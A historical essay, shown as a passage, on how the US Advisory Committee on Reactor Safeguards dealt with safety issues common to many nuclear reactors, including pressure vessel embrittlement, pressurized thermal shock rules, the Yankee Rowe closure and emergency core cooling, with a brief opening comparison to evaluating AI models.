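# Safety problems shared by many reactors: how the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards tracked them, and what that suggests for AI models

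## How reactors were licensed one at a time, and where the advisory committee stood

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) is a panel of independent experts that has advised the United States government on nuclear reactor safety since 1953. It first advised the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and, from 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory role. The committee reviewed reactors one application at a time, but from the mid-1960s it repeatedly encountered dangers shared by every plant of a given type. This raised the question of how a regulator should handle a danger that isn't specific to one application. People now ask the same question about artificial intelligence, because developers and outside testers mostly check AI models one by one, while some weaknesses appear in models from several companies.

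### How a light-water reactor makes heat

A nuclear plant boils water to turn a turbine, as a coal plant does. The heat comes from fission, in which neutrons split uranium-235 nuclei and release more neutrons. In a light-water reactor, the kind that American utilities bought almost exclusively in the 1960s, ordinary water carries heat away from the fuel and slows the neutrons, so they split uranium-235 more readily. Manufacturers enrich the uranium from its natural 0.7 percent uranium-235 to about 3 percent, form it into oxide pellets and load them into metal tubes called cladding. Bundles of these tubes make up the core.

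Light-water reactors come in two types, which the NRC's historian, Walker (1992), traces to two rival companies in *Containing the Atom*. Westinghouse developed the pressurized-water reactor (PWR) from its work on submarines. In a PWR, the water around the fuel is kept under enough pressure that it cannot boil. It passes its heat through a steam generator to a separate loop, where steam forms and drives the turbine. General Electric's boiling-water reactor (BWR) has a single loop, in which water boils as it passes through the core and the steam goes straight to the turbine. The two types also have different safety equipment, so every PWR can share a weakness that no BWR has.

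The core sits inside the pressure vessel, a steel container with walls three to ten inches thick in the plants of the time. The vessel also holds the coolant and supports the water inlet pipes and the machinery that moves the control rods. The rods contain boron or cadmium, which absorb neutrons. Pushing all the rods in rapidly, which engineers call a scram, stops the fission. Instruments trigger a scram automatically if power, heat or pressure goes too high, and an operator can also trigger one by hand.

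The containment is a steel or concrete shell around the vessel and its steam equipment, often domed and as high as twenty stories. It is meant to keep radioactive material in even if everything inside fails. The emergency core cooling system is the set of pumps, tanks and pipes that puts water back on the core when the normal supply is lost.

### What happens when the coolant escapes

By the mid-1960s, reactor engineers worried most about the loss-of-coolant accident. It begins with a break in the piping that carries water through the core. The water is hot and under pressure, so it rushes out, much of it as steam. The control rods go in and fission stops.

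The emergency continues after shutdown because the fragments left over from earlier fission are radioactive and keep giving off heat as they decay, which control rods cannot stop. At the moment of shutdown, this decay heat is about 7 percent of the heat the core was producing before, on Walker's figures. The ACRS (1970) reviewed two units planned at Midland, Michigan, whose cores were to produce up to 2,452 megawatts of heat each. Seven percent of that is roughly 170 megawatts, released in a vessel that is losing its water.

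In the worst case, the core can overheat in seconds. The emergency cooling system then has to flood or spray it, depending on the design, before the cladding fails and the fuel melts. The pellets and cladding hold back much of the radioactive material as long as they stay intact. If they break, filters and scrubbers inside the building collect some of what escapes, and the containment has to hold the rest.

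For some years engineers treated the containment as the barrier that would work even if the others failed. In the mid-1960s the committee came to see that a melted core might break the containment too. If it could, the public's protection depended on the emergency cooling, which nobody could fully test under the conditions of a real accident.

### Two licences and four sets of readers

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Congress gave the AEC the job of both promoting and regulating nuclear power. A utility needed a construction permit to build a plant and, years later, an operating licence to run it. Congress split the decision so that construction could start before engineers had answered every technical question about operation.

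Walker describes the application process as of 1964. The utility first talked informally with the staff (the AEC's own engineers and lawyers) about possible sites. It then filed an application whose main part was a "preliminary hazards summary report". The report had to give "reasonable assurance" that the utility could build and run the plant without endangering the public, but it did not have to contain the complete design of the safety systems.

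The staff reviewed the site, the design calculations, the containment and the safety systems, usually found gaps, and met with the utility and the reactor's maker until none remained. The committee received its own copy at the start and reviewed it at the same time. An Atomic Safety and Licensing Board of one hearing examiner and two technical experts then held a public hearing. Finally, the five AEC commissioners could review the board's decision or let it stand, and anyone who still objected could go to the federal courts.

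When the plant was nearly built, the utility filed a final report with the completed design, and the staff and the committee reviewed the plant again. This time a public hearing was optional.

The later stages of review added less scrutiny than their number suggests. No applicant went to a hearing while the staff still opposed it, so the staff and the utility were on the same side before the board. After industry complained about duplication, the AEC also told its boards not to repeat the technical review in uncontested cases. For an ordinary application, the committee was therefore the only body outside the staff that examined the engineering closely.

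### The committee and its letters

The AEC created the ACRS in 1953 by merging two older committees. The first was the Reactor Safeguards Committee, which the AEC set up in June 1947 to look into the hazards of its own reactors, according to the NRC's *ACRS History*. Its chairman, the physicist Edward Teller, is supposed to have said that it was "about as popular—and as necessary—as a traffic cop". The second, formed in 1950, advised on where to put reactors.

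The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards owes its legal standing to a dispute recounted in Nuclear News' *The enduring legacy of ACRS* (2023). In 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison asked to build a fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The design was much more experimental than a light-water plant. The committee told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), in an internal report, that there was not enough information to show that the reactor could run without hazard to the public. The AEC refused to give the report to the state of Michigan, and offered it to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy only on the condition that it stay secret. The AEC then issued the permit despite the report, but added the word "conditional" to it.

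Congress responded in 1957 by writing the committee into law, ordering it to review every plant application, and requiring that its reports on licensing cases be public. It did not give the committee a veto. In a case like Lake Erie, the AEC could still have overruled its advisers under the new law, but it would have had to do so publicly.

The AEC appointed the committee's fifteen members for four-year terms. Most had full-time jobs in universities or national laboratories. Employees of the nuclear industry could not serve, though some retired ones did. The committee met for about three days a month, and smaller subcommittees met in between. The members chose their own chairman and agenda, and they concentrated on what was new in a design rather than repeating the staff's work. Walker notes that the members favoured nuclear power, as the AEC's own people did, but had much less of an institutional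 stake in its rapid growth.

The committee ended each review with a letter to the AEC's chairman. The letter was usually favourable, but it often named matters that the utility still had to settle before it could have an operating licence. A member who disagreed strongly could add a dissent. The NRC's *A Compilation of Reports of The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (1985) gathers more than 1,000 of the committee's reports from 1957 to 1984 into six volumes, and project reviews fill the first three. In his foreword, the committee's chairman, David Ward, described the plant letters as "statements of approval, often with caveats", and the problems shared by many reactors first appear in those caveats.

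### Why a letter for each plant began to strain

Licensing reactors one at a time suited a small industry with many kinds of reactor, because such different machines needed separate letters from the committee. The NRC's *ACRS 1965 Letter Reports* has 25 entries. Of these, 18 each cover a single facility, and many of those are unusual, including a molten-salt experiment, a nuclear merchant ship and an army reactor that needed a new vessel.

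Utilities ordered seven reactors in 1965, twenty in 1966 and thirty-one in 1967. Between 1965 and 1970 the staff grew by about half, while its load of licensing and inspection cases grew roughly sevenfold. The committee stayed at fifteen part-time members. According to the NRC's list for 1968, it sent out at least nine plant letters between 12 March and 15 May of that year, nearly all of them about large commercial stations.

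Industry's remedy was for the committee to do less. In 1965 the AEC appointed a panel under William Mitchell, the AEC's former general counsel, made up mostly of employees of and consultants to nuclear companies. The panel proposed that the committee review only the applications it found interesting and leave the rest to the staff. Three years later Craig Hosmer, a congressman on the Joint Committee, suggested to an industry audience, half joking, that the ACRS be abolished, and the audience gave him a standing ovation.

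The Mitchell panel's concern about duplication was reasonable. The committee's fifteen part-time members could not read dozens of long applications with equal care, and they had seen much of the material before. But someone who sees only the unusual plants can easily miss a danger common to many, and the panel's proposal did nothing about such dangers.

The increasing size of reactors made matters worse. When the boom began, operating experience came from plants of about 200 electrical megawatts or less. Manufacturers scaled up their designs without waiting to see how mid-sized plants behaved. Oyster Creek in New Jersey, at 515 megawatts, was ordered in 1963 and started commercial operation in 1969. In those six years, the AEC issued construction permits for 38 larger plants. The two-step licence was sensible enough for a single experimental plant, but now a question left open at the construction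 stage was open at dozens of sites at once, with construction already under way.

Utilities also wanted to build closer to their customers, because power lines were expensive. In December 1962 Consolidated Edison applied to put a 1,000-megawatt reactor at Ravenswood, in Queens, about a mile and a half from Central Park. The AEC's sample calculation for a reactor of that power put the nearest population centre at least 21.5 miles away. Five million people lived or worked within five miles of Ravenswood. The company's chairman, Harland Forbes, did not think the location mattered. He said, "Either these plants are safe to build or they're not".

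The committee treated safety as a matter of degree. Herbert Kouts, its chairman in 1964, told the AEC that protection came from distance and safety equipment together, and that equipment which took the place of distance had to be "extraordinarily reliable". The AEC eventually kept reactors out of the most crowded sites, but it never adopted a formal rule or said how crowded a site could be. At the sites in between, safety depended on equipment that was much the same from plant to plant.

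Some dangers were local, and a letter about a single plant was the right way to address them. When the committee asked how a reactor at Malibu would withstand a tsunami, the answer depended on that stretch of coast. Reviewing one plant could also improve others. In 1964 the committee asked for a study of what would happen at Connecticut Yankee if a control rod shot out of the core, and changes to the design of other large reactors followed.

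But designs also changed between applications, so solving a safety problem for one reactor could leave it unsolved at another. By August 1966, under pressure from the committee, General Electric had offered a second core-flooding system and automatic pressure relief for Dresden 3, in Illinois. The committee had written favourably about Dresden 2, on the same site, nine months earlier, and the Dresden 3 review was poorly suited to deciding what to do about the earlier reactor.

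General rules might have helped, but they were slow to arrive. The AEC published draft design criteria for all plants in November 1965, was still redrafting them in February 1967, and put them into its regulations in 1971. Nunzio Palladino, the committee's chairman during the redrafting, asked the AEC to keep the warning that detailed designs would need further criteria. Until the criteria were final, reviewers relied on judgment for each plant.

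So the same concerns appeared in letter after letter. The committee sometimes wrote about reactors in general, as in *Reactor Pressure Vessels* (ACRS, 1965), a letter it sent on the day it approved Dresden 2. More often it addressed shared problems while reviewing individual reactors. In September 1967 the ACRS (1967) wrote to Harold Price, the head of the staff, about matters that its recent reports had marked as "significant for all large water-cooled power reactors". It planned to keep investigating them during its reviews of specific projects.

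This had an advantage, because a utility that wants a permit has a reason to produce answers. The weakness is that each utility needs only an answer good enough for its own permit. When the committee reviewed Midland in June 1970, it described the plant's steam supply and emergency cooling systems as "essentially identical" to those of Oconee and Rancho Seco, which it had already reviewed. The three sites had six units in total, and any flaw in the common design would be in all of them. The committee's letters on individual plants came to include a stock paragraph referring to earlier letters, and in December 1972 the committee began to list the shared problems together. The ACRS's *Status of Generic Items Relating to Light-Water Reactors* (1976) shows that even then the list included only problems the committee had already cited in its letters on projects and related matters.

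## Pressure vessel failure, from a 1965 letter to a screening rule

A reactor has spare pumps and spare generators, but only one pressure vessel. If the vessel splits open, water can drain out faster than the emergency pumps replace it. *Yankee Rowe and Reactor Vessel Safety* (Lochbaum, 2018) therefore counts the vessel among the very few exceptions to the practice of giving each safety function a backup.

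The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a code for building nuclear vessels in 1963. Reactor experts at the time thought a gross vessel failure so implausible that they designed nothing to cope with one. In April 1965 C. Rogers McCullough, a former chairman of the committee, told a symposium that this confidence had weak support. Ordinary industrial vessels had a good record partly because inspectors examined them regularly and owners repaired the flaws. Nobody had inspected and repaired nuclear vessels this way, and research on how radiation changes steel had only just begun.

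### Two letters on one day

According to Walker, the question became pressing when Commonwealth Edison applied to build Dresden 2 in rural Illinois. David Okrent, a committee member and nuclear physicist at Argonne National Laboratory, asked General Electric what would happen if the vessel ruptured. A company representative thought the containment could withstand a partial break but not a complete one. The committee members disagreed about whether a complete break was possible. They decided to approve Dresden 2 and write separately to the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, about vessels in general. They sent both letters on 24 November 1965.

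In the general letter, the ACRS told Seaborg that designers based their containment designs on the assumption that a sudden, large rupture of the vessel was "incredible". The designers cited their care in making and inspecting vessels, their practice of raising the pressure only when the steel was warm enough not to be brittle, and the excellent record of large vessels built to the ASME code. The committee agreed that a rupture violent enough to break the containment was very unlikely, and saw "no undue hazard" to the public.

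It still asked for more work on prevention: better stress analysis, better inspection in the factory and during the vessel's life, and better ways to judge how steel becomes brittle and how flaws spread. It also asked for ways to limit the damage if a vessel broke anyway. Designers might make the containment strong enough to withstand the pressure and any flying metal. They might also make the core cooling work even if the vessel had moved and split. If neither measure could save the containment, the plant would need some other way to stop a large uncontrolled release.

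The committee thought such designs would be "desirable, even prudent" in many future plants because it expected reactors to become more numerous, larger and closer to cities. The same chance of failure per reactor is harder to accept with a hundred large reactors near cities than with one remote reactor.

The committee asked for much less in its *Report on Dresden Nuclear Power Station* (1965). Dresden 2 was to produce 2,255 megawatts of heat, about three times as much as Dresden 1, so the committee told the vessel's designers to watch for problems caused by its size, such as vibration. It asked that General Electric or independent experts check the stress report, and that inspectors have access to look for flaws. It didn't ask Commonwealth Edison to design the plant for a vessel failure. The site was far from large populations, and the members didn't want their approval to set a precedent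 for city reactors.

The same thing happened four months later with a Westinghouse reactor planned for Rochester, New York. The committee's *Report on Brookwood Nuclear Station Unit No. 1* (1966) attached "considerable importance" to the applicant's plans for quality control and for tracking the vessel's brittleness, and suggested that the applicant look into better inspection, but made no request about rupture. Applicants now supported the prevention measures, but none supported the request to design for rupture.

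### The AEC acts on prevention

The AEC had no warning of the general letter and did not welcome it. When it made the letter public, it attached its own statement, which it had never done before. In the statement, the AEC promised an expanded research programme and said that it would go on establishing the safety of each reactor by analysis "on a case-by-case basis", although the letter was about an assumption built into every containment.

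Industry was angrier. One anonymous representative complained, "We always have to prove—they can just think, opine." Another asked where it would stop if the committee could simply think up things to protect against. A spokesman for Babcock and Wilcox, which made reactor vessels, believed the possibility of a massive failure had been "reduced to zero".

The complaint about where it would stop is reasonable, since no company can prove that an accident is impossible and a reviewer can always imagine one more. But the committee had named specific gaps in knowledge that research could narrow, including the effect of radiation and the behaviour of thicker walls. The claim of zero risk had much less support, because nobody had yet run a large power reactor for a full working life.

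A few weeks later the committee met the commissioners, who worried about keeping nuclear power competitive with coal. The committee members thought better inspection would be affordable, but nobody knew what designing for rupture would cost. The staff also objected to requiring stricter designs only for city reactors. They thought that if the AEC required a protection near cities, it would have to require it everywhere. This made the committee's second request far more expensive, because it was meant mainly for populated sites but would now apply to every plant.

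The staff did act on prevention. They told industry that they would check whether each new design allowed inspectors to examine the vessel. In August 1967 the AEC issued detailed criteria for making vessels, although it normally left such matters to engineering societies. One criterion required the owner to employ a qualified person to make sure that the manufacturer did the work properly.

The criteria were officially only guidance. An industry panel said some of them were impossible to meet with existing technology, and ASME spokesmen thought them too detailed for a code. But ASME later adopted a number of them, and in the meantime the AEC made each applicant explain how it would follow the criteria. Changing the ASME code was a good way to address a shared problem because a change applied to vessels for many plants without a separate argument over each.

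### How a vessel becomes easier to break

Vessel steel is tough when it is hot and brittle when it is cold. Engineers measure its resistance to cracking as fracture toughness, which stays low at low temperatures, rises steeply over a middle range and levels off at high temperatures. They test samples to find a "reference temperature" that marks where the steep rise occurs. A lower reference temperature is better because the steel then stays tough at lower temperatures.

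Fast neutrons from the core raise the reference temperature over the years by knocking atoms in the steel out of place. The damage is greatest in the beltline, the band of the vessel wall beside the core, and copper in the steel makes the damage worse. Bender (1982), a member of the committee, wrote in a draft titled *Pressurized Thermal Shock (PTS) in Nuclear Power Plant Reactor Vessels* that manufacturers of earlier vessels had used welding rods coated with copper, which left as much as 0.35 percent copper in the welds. Embrittlement therefore depended partly on how the manufacturer had welded the vessel, regardless of which utility bought it.

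Whether a crack grows depends on the load at its tip as well as on the steel. For a simple crack in a plate under tension, engineers calculate a stress intensity:

K = σ√(πa)

Here σ is the stress pulling the crack open and a is half the crack's length. The crack starts to run when K exceeds the steel's toughness. It stops if it reaches a region where K is below a second measured value, the arrest toughness. Because K is proportional to the square root of a, if the toughness falls to a quarter, a crack one-sixteenth as long can start to run under the same stress.

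Cold water can supply that stress. A vessel normally runs at more than 500 degrees Fahrenheit, and emergency water may be as cold as 40. When cold water reaches the inner wall, the hot metal behind it keeps the cooled steel from shrinking, so the inner surface is stretched. That surface is also the coldest part of the wall and has the most neutron damage. A crack that starts there may stop when it reaches warmer, tougher steel deeper in the wall. But if the water inside is still under high pressure, that adds to the load and may drive the crack all the way through. Engineers call this combination of cooling and high pressure pressurized thermal shock.

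### Testing thick steel

In its *Report on Reactor Safety Research Program* (1966), sent that October, the committee proposed research to address its worries about vessels. It asked for practical ways to inspect vessels regularly, and for a strong programme on thick steel that would cover neutron damage and flaws of various sizes. It also wanted to know whether a crack in the stainless steel lining could spread into the vessel wall. It asked the AEC to collect information on other industries' experience, including from insurance companies. The committee added that the results would help it review the many expected applications faster.

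The Heavy Section Steel Technology programme, which the government sponsored with industry's cooperation, did much of the work on steel. Its engineers broke large, deliberately flawed vessels and found that a flawed vessel could shatter when the steel was near its low plateau of toughness. On the high plateau, the steel stretched instead, and a crack could leak and give warning before the vessel broke.

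The committee worried that a vessel might still be dangerous after it began to leak, and in March 1971 it asked how one would fail if the pressure continued after the wall had cracked. The programme's staff tested this in June 1976 at a naval weapons centre in Virginia, using gas to pressurize a flawed vessel with walls six inches thick. At 20,900 pounds per square inch, the remaining steel behind the flaw gave way, but a thin steel patch under the flaw kept the gas in and maintained the load. The crack went through the wall and then essentially stopped.

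The Nuclear Regulatory Commission told the committee that the worst accident pressure it could predict for a PWR corresponded to about 18,000 pounds per square inch in the test vessel. A crack through the wall would therefore not cause a catastrophic failure, and emergency water could stay in the vessel. This was good evidence for a hot vessel but not for one with a cold, embrittled wall, because the steel in the test was warm enough to be on its high plateau of toughness.

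### One in a million

The committee published its own report on vessel integrity, WASH-1285, in 1974. The committee concluded that a vessel built and inspected to the ASME code had less than one chance in a million per year of "disruptive failure", and an even lower chance of a failure that the plant's safety systems couldn't handle. The figure was roughly in line with other work of the time. The Savannah River Site's *Optimization of Inservice Inspection of Pressure Vessels* cites studies that generally put the chance of disruptive failure from fatigue cracks at no more than one in 100,000 to one in a million per year.

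Nobody could check such a number against experience. A hundred reactors, each with one chance in a million per year, would together average one failure in about 10,000 years. The AEC's *Technical report on analysis of pressure vessel statistics from fossil-fueled power plant* (1974) drew on a much longer record from conventional power stations, the kind of evidence the committee had asked for in 1966. But conventional vessels aren't exposed to neutrons from a reactor core, so their record is no guide to how neutrons affect steel.

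The estimate therefore depended on the committee's premises, which Bender lists. Manufacturers used steels and welds with well-known properties. Engineers understood neutron damage well enough to allow for it cautiously. Inspectors could find a significant flaw before it grew dangerous. Operators could keep the vessel hot enough whenever the stress on it was high. If a vessel became brittle, its owner could restore the steel by annealing it (heating it to about 750 degrees Fahrenheit).

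### Rancho Seco and the cold vessel

Thermal shock was already on the committee's list of shared problems in 1972. In its February 1974 update, the ACRS counted several related items as resolved, including in-service inspection, the tracking of brittleness and an independent check of stress calculations. The committee had asked for such a check at Dresden 2, and the ASME code now covered it. Thermal shock remained open until the steel programme could supply data on irradiated metal.

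The item was about cold emergency water after a loss-of-coolant accident. A large break also releases the pressure, which removes part of the load on a crack. In 1978 an accident at Rancho Seco in California showed that a vessel could be cold and at high pressure at the same time. The feedwater system failed, the operators lost some of their instruments, and after the reactor had shut down, cold water flowed at full rate into a steam generator. This drew heat from the reactor's coolant, which then chilled the vessel. Pumps then raised the pressure again.

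The vessel survived. It was too new to have become very brittle, and Bender notes that a fracture would also have needed a large enough crack in the wrong place and direction. Many experts thought this combination was so unlikely that thermal shock wasn't a serious danger if operators were careful. Still, Rancho Seco had disproved the assumption that operators could always keep a stressed vessel hot.

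The NRC designated pressurized thermal shock as Unresolved Safety Issue A-49. Unresolved safety issues are a formal class of serious shared problems that the NRC must report to Congress. In March 1982 the NRC's chairman, Nunzio Palladino, asked the committee to criticise the staff's plans. As a committee member in 1965, he had argued for learning much more about how large vessels perform.

Bender led the working group that prepared the answer. He thought the premises of the 1974 estimate still generally held, but his draft reported little improvement since then in finding flaws. Ultrasonic inspection worked best a quarter of the way into the wall or deeper, while thermal shock was most likely to start a crack near the inner surface. Nobody had worked out whether owners could anneal the vessels in question. After a small break, operators also needed to keep cold water flowing to protect the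 core, even though that water chilled the vessel.

The three groups of plant owners told the NRC there was no immediate danger. They ruled out a repeat of Rancho Seco because they expected their control systems to work or their operators to react quickly. Pacific Northwest Laboratory reviewed eight reactors for the NRC. It also expected none of the vessels to fail for several more years, but it found that operators often had to step in to stop an event before it became dangerous. It recommended better procedures and training within a year.

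### A limit for every pressurized-water reactor

The staff proposed limits on the reference temperature. A vessel below its limit could keep running, and the owner of a vessel expected to exceed its limit would have to justify further operation. According to *ACRS Comments on Draft NRC Evaluation of Pressurized Thermal Shock* (Dircks, 1982), the committee found the limits reasonable given what was then known and thought they left utilities enough time to act. The NRC made them binding in 1985.

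The rule, 10 CFR 50.61, appears in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Fracture toughness requirements for protection against pressurized thermal shock events*. It currently sets a limit of 270 degrees Fahrenheit for plates, forgings and axial (lengthwise) welds, and 300 degrees for circumferential welds. Internal pressure puts twice as much stress around a cylinder's circumference as along its length, so a lengthwise crack is more dangerous.

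The utility has to calculate the reference temperature that each part of the beltline will have when the plant's licence expires:

reference temperature = initial value + margin + shift

The shift is the effect of the neutrons:

shift = CF × f^(0.28 − 0.10 log₁₀ f)

Here f is the number of fast neutrons that have struck each square centimetre of the inner wall, in units of 10¹⁹. CF is a chemistry factor that the utility looks up using the steel's copper and nickel content. The margin covers uncertainty in the measurements and the formula.

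An axial weld with 0.26 percent copper and 0.60 percent nickel has a chemistry factor of 180. In this example, its initial value is 0 degrees and its margin is 56 degrees, twice the standard deviation that the rule assigns to the shift in welds. At f = 1, the power of f equals 1, so the shift is 180 degrees and the total is 236. At f = 3, the exponent is about 0.232, so the shift is about 232 degrees and the total is about 288. The last column of the table shows the same weld with only 0.05 percent copper, which has a chemistry factor of 68.

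| Neutron dose f | Shift, 0.26% copper | Reference temperature, 0.26% copper | Reference temperature, 0.05% copper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 °F | 236 °F | 124 °F |
| 2 | 214 °F | 270 °F | 137 °F |
| 3 | 232 °F | 288 °F | 144 °F |

The high-copper weld reaches its limit at f = 2, while the low-copper weld is still far below it at f = 3. The damage also slows with time. The first unit of neutrons adds 180 degrees, and the next two together add about 52. If the high-copper weld ran around the vessel instead of along it, it would still be within the 300-degree limit at f = 3.

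A utility that expects to exceed a limit must first do what is reasonably practicable to slow the damage. It can rearrange the fuel so that fewer neutrons reach the wall, which Bender thought could cut the rate by up to a factor of four in some plants. If that isn't enough, the utility must submit a safety analysis at least three years before it expects to cross the limit, and the NRC may approve further operation case by case. Annealing the vessel is another option.

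This arrangement sensibly divides the work between general rules and individual reviews. The NRC applies one formula to every PWR, and only the plants that exceed the limit need a long examination of their own. In the 1982 staff paper behind the limits, a reference temperature of 270 degrees corresponded to about five through-wall cracks per million vessel-years. The limit marks the risk the staff chose to tolerate before looking harder, not a temperature above which a vessel suddenly becomes unsafe.

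### Yankee Rowe

Yankee Rowe, a small PWR in Massachusetts, showed how much the method depends on good data. The plant had run commercially since 1961, with a reactor vessel made by Babcock and Wilcox. By the late 1980s it was the leading PWR in a national effort to let reactors run beyond their 40-year licences. Its owner calculated that the vessel would have enough margin until at least 2020.

The NRC's engineers disagreed, and the owner had little evidence to persuade them. Plants keep small samples of steel inside the vessel and periodically remove them to measure the actual damage. Workers at Yankee Rowe had taken out all the samples in 1965, after vibration shook two loose, so the owner used data from a Belgian reactor instead. The manufacturer had also worked the vessel's plates at higher temperatures than normal, which left them with coarse grains, while the standard formulas came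 from steel with normal grains. Depending on the assumptions used, the vessel appeared either able to last indefinitely or already short of the required margin.

In September 1990 Pryor Randall, an NRC engineer, called the owner's argument about grain size "sophistry" in an internal memo. In June 1991 the Union of Concerned Scientists and a New England group petitioned for an immediate shutdown. The Union is an advocacy group, and Lochbaum later wrote his account for it. The NRC refused in July, finding no undue risk, but said the plant couldn't run past 15 April 1992 unless the owner had settled the uncertainties. It also told the owner to make vessel failure five to ten times less likely.

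Lochbaum mocks the idea that a reactor could be safe in July and unsafe 259 days later. A deadline is easier to defend than he allows, because a small yearly risk adds up to less over a few months than over many years. But the NRC's calculation of that risk depended on the same missing data, so his criticism is harder to dismiss.

The owner claimed in August that its plan would make failure 20 times less likely. The staff found that this assumed the main coolant pumps would almost always keep running in an accident and mix the cold water with the hot. If the pumps stopped, the chance of failure doubled. On 30 September the staff recommended a shutdown, and the owner closed the plant the next day. In February 1992 the owner decided that settling the argument wasn't worth the expense, and the reactor never ran again.

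The plant closed because its owner couldn't show that the vessel was sound, and the NRC staff wouldn't accept favourable assumptions in place of measurements. No test ever showed that the vessel was too brittle. Lochbaum, though his group was a party to the dispute, judges that the NRC regulated this case about right.

### Why nobody designed for a broken vessel

In July 1968 the committee was reviewing Commonwealth Edison's two reactors at Zion, Illinois, in a fairly populated area, and it drafted a letter to Seaborg. It praised advances in preventing vessel failure through better design, manufacture and inspection, but noted much less progress on protection if a vessel did rupture. It wanted "substantial additional measures" before reactors went to much more crowded sites. The committee never sent the letter. Okrent made a similar point in comments attached to the Zion report, but he didn't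 oppose the permit.

There were good reasons to concentrate on prevention. It is very hard to design a cooling system that still works after the vessel around the core has split and moved, and nobody had shown that one could be built. Better welds and inspections were available immediately and made every kind of vessel failure less likely. The AEC kept reactors out of the most crowded sites, which removed some of the committee's original reason for asking. By 1968 the committee and the AEC were also turning their attention to core melting.

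Later research also favoured prevention. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) study found that the vessels in American PWRs don't come close to becoming brittle enough for thermal shock to break them, even well beyond 40 years of operation. The NRC's *Alternate Fracture Toughness Requirements for Protection Against Pressurized Thermal Shock Events* (2010) called the analysis behind the older limits "unnecessarily conservative" and gave utilities a second way to comply.

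The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) objects that nuclear risk assessments assume vessels cannot fail, even though embrittlement forced Yankee Rowe to close. Yankee Rowe's vessel never broke, so the case is weak evidence that vessels do break, but it is better evidence that risk assessments should include vessel failure, because for at least a year neither the owner nor the NRC could say how likely it was. Prevention works only if someone knows the condition of the steel. Nobody knew it at Yankee Rowe, and the plant had no other protection if the vessel broke.

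## Emergency core cooling, from separate hearings to one rule

About seven months after its letter on pressure vessels, the committee began asking about a second accident that might break the containment, even if the vessel didn't split. If a large pipe broke and the emergency cooling then failed, the core would melt, and in the largest new reactors the melted fuel might get out of the building.

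Engineers trusted the containment in small plants to hold even a melted core. But larger cores give off more decay heat, and Walker explains that manufacturers hadn't enlarged the containment buildings in proportion. Molten fuel might burn through the bottom of the vessel and then through the concrete floor. Engineers called this the China syndrome because the fuel would be moving down into the earth, as if toward China. The fuel might also cause a steam explosion when it met water, or release explosive gases.

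### Dresden 3 and Indian Point 2

The committee encountered the problem while reviewing two applications in the summer of 1966. Dresden 3 was a copy of a reactor it had approved the year before, and one member, Theos Thompson, expected "a very easy time" with it. The other reactor was Indian Point 2, which Consolidated Edison wanted to build in a fairly populous part of New York State. It was to produce 2,758 megawatts of heat, more than any reactor the AEC had yet considered licensing. In June the members asked what would happen at Dresden if the core melted. Neither the utility nor General Electric had a satisfactory answer, so the committee held up both applications.

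The manufacturers responded mainly by promising to keep the core from melting. General Electric added emergency cooling equipment at Dresden. Westinghouse planned two independent systems to flood the core at Indian Point 2. It also offered a "core catcher", a water-cooled steel tank under the vessel to catch and solidify molten fuel. Westinghouse didn't regard the tank as a proven safeguard, and at a later review the committee agreed that the plant could do without it.

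The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards approved both reactors on 16 August 1966. In its Dresden 3 letter, the committee wrote that the cooling systems had a "high probability of guarding against core meltdown" after a pipe break. But it thought several of them might fail together for related reasons, so it also wanted the utility to make a pipe break less likely through better inspection and leak detection. The committee's *Report on Indian Point Nuclear Generating Unit No. 2* (1966) makes the same request and adds that the plant's emergency systems needed to deliver more water.

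As in 1965, the members also wanted to address the whole industry. David Okrent, by then the chairman, drafted a general letter with Nunzio Palladino and Harry Monson, a nuclear engineer. They asked for reactors that could withstand a melted core if the emergency cooling failed, and for emergency cooling that was less likely to fail. They wanted both to be highly developed within two years.

This time the committee showed its draft to the staff first, and the commissioners asked it not to send the letter. They thought the accident was very unlikely and that the letter might mislead the public, some of whom already opposed Indian Point 2. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, offered to set up a task force instead. Some committee members protested that they had approved the two reactors on the understanding that the letter would go out. The committee still agreed not to send it, partly because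 it worried about its standing with industry. It had obtained better cooling at two sites but gave up its chance to raise the problem with every manufacturer and utility at once.

That October, fuel melted in a real power reactor, the fast breeder on Lake Erie whose permit the committee had questioned ten years earlier. Two of its 103 fuel assemblies partly melted after loose pieces of zirconium blocked the flow of coolant. The builders had installed the zirconium to limit the damage if fuel ever melted. The reactor was small and used liquid sodium instead of water, so the accident was weak evidence about Dresden or Indian Point, but it showed that a safety feature could cause the kind of accident it was meant to control.

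### The Ergen report

William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a former member of the committee, chaired the task force. Six of its other members came from industry and five from national laboratories and research institutions that the AEC funded. The AEC wanted a report in about two months, but the report took a year. Ergen told the committee in December 1966 that the group's membership might make its report too optimistic. He and a minority of the members considered dissenting but dropped the idea after the others agreed to revise the text.

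The report came out in October 1967. According to Walker, it was the first official public acknowledgement that a loss-of-coolant accident could breach the containment. If the largest pipe broke completely and the emergency cooling didn't work, the melted core would probably get through the containment within a few hours to a few days. The task force nevertheless concluded that the public could place "sufficient reliance" on existing emergency cooling to prevent a meltdown. It recommended more research on that cooling and higher standards for pipes, pumps and valves, but suggested only a "small-scale, tempered effort" on designs that could survive a melted core.

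These conclusions meant that public safety depended on the emergency cooling, because if the pumps failed in a large reactor, the containment could fail as a result.

The committee complained in February 1968 that the task force had told it little about new designs, the subject it had asked about. The staff accepted the two main methods, spraying the core and flooding it, but objected that the test data were too limited to show that the systems would work in an accident. The AEC published the report as quietly as it could. Its press release didn't describe the findings, and the agency withdrew the report's catalogue number, which made copies harder to order.

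### Waiting for LOFT

The AEC was counting on a project in Idaho called LOFT, for loss-of-fluid test, to supply the missing data. The original plan was to let a small reactor lose its coolant and melt. In 1967 the AEC decided that researchers would instead break a pipe in a 50-megawatt reactor and see whether emergency water could save the core. Smaller tests without nuclear fuel would come first and help engineers check their calculations.

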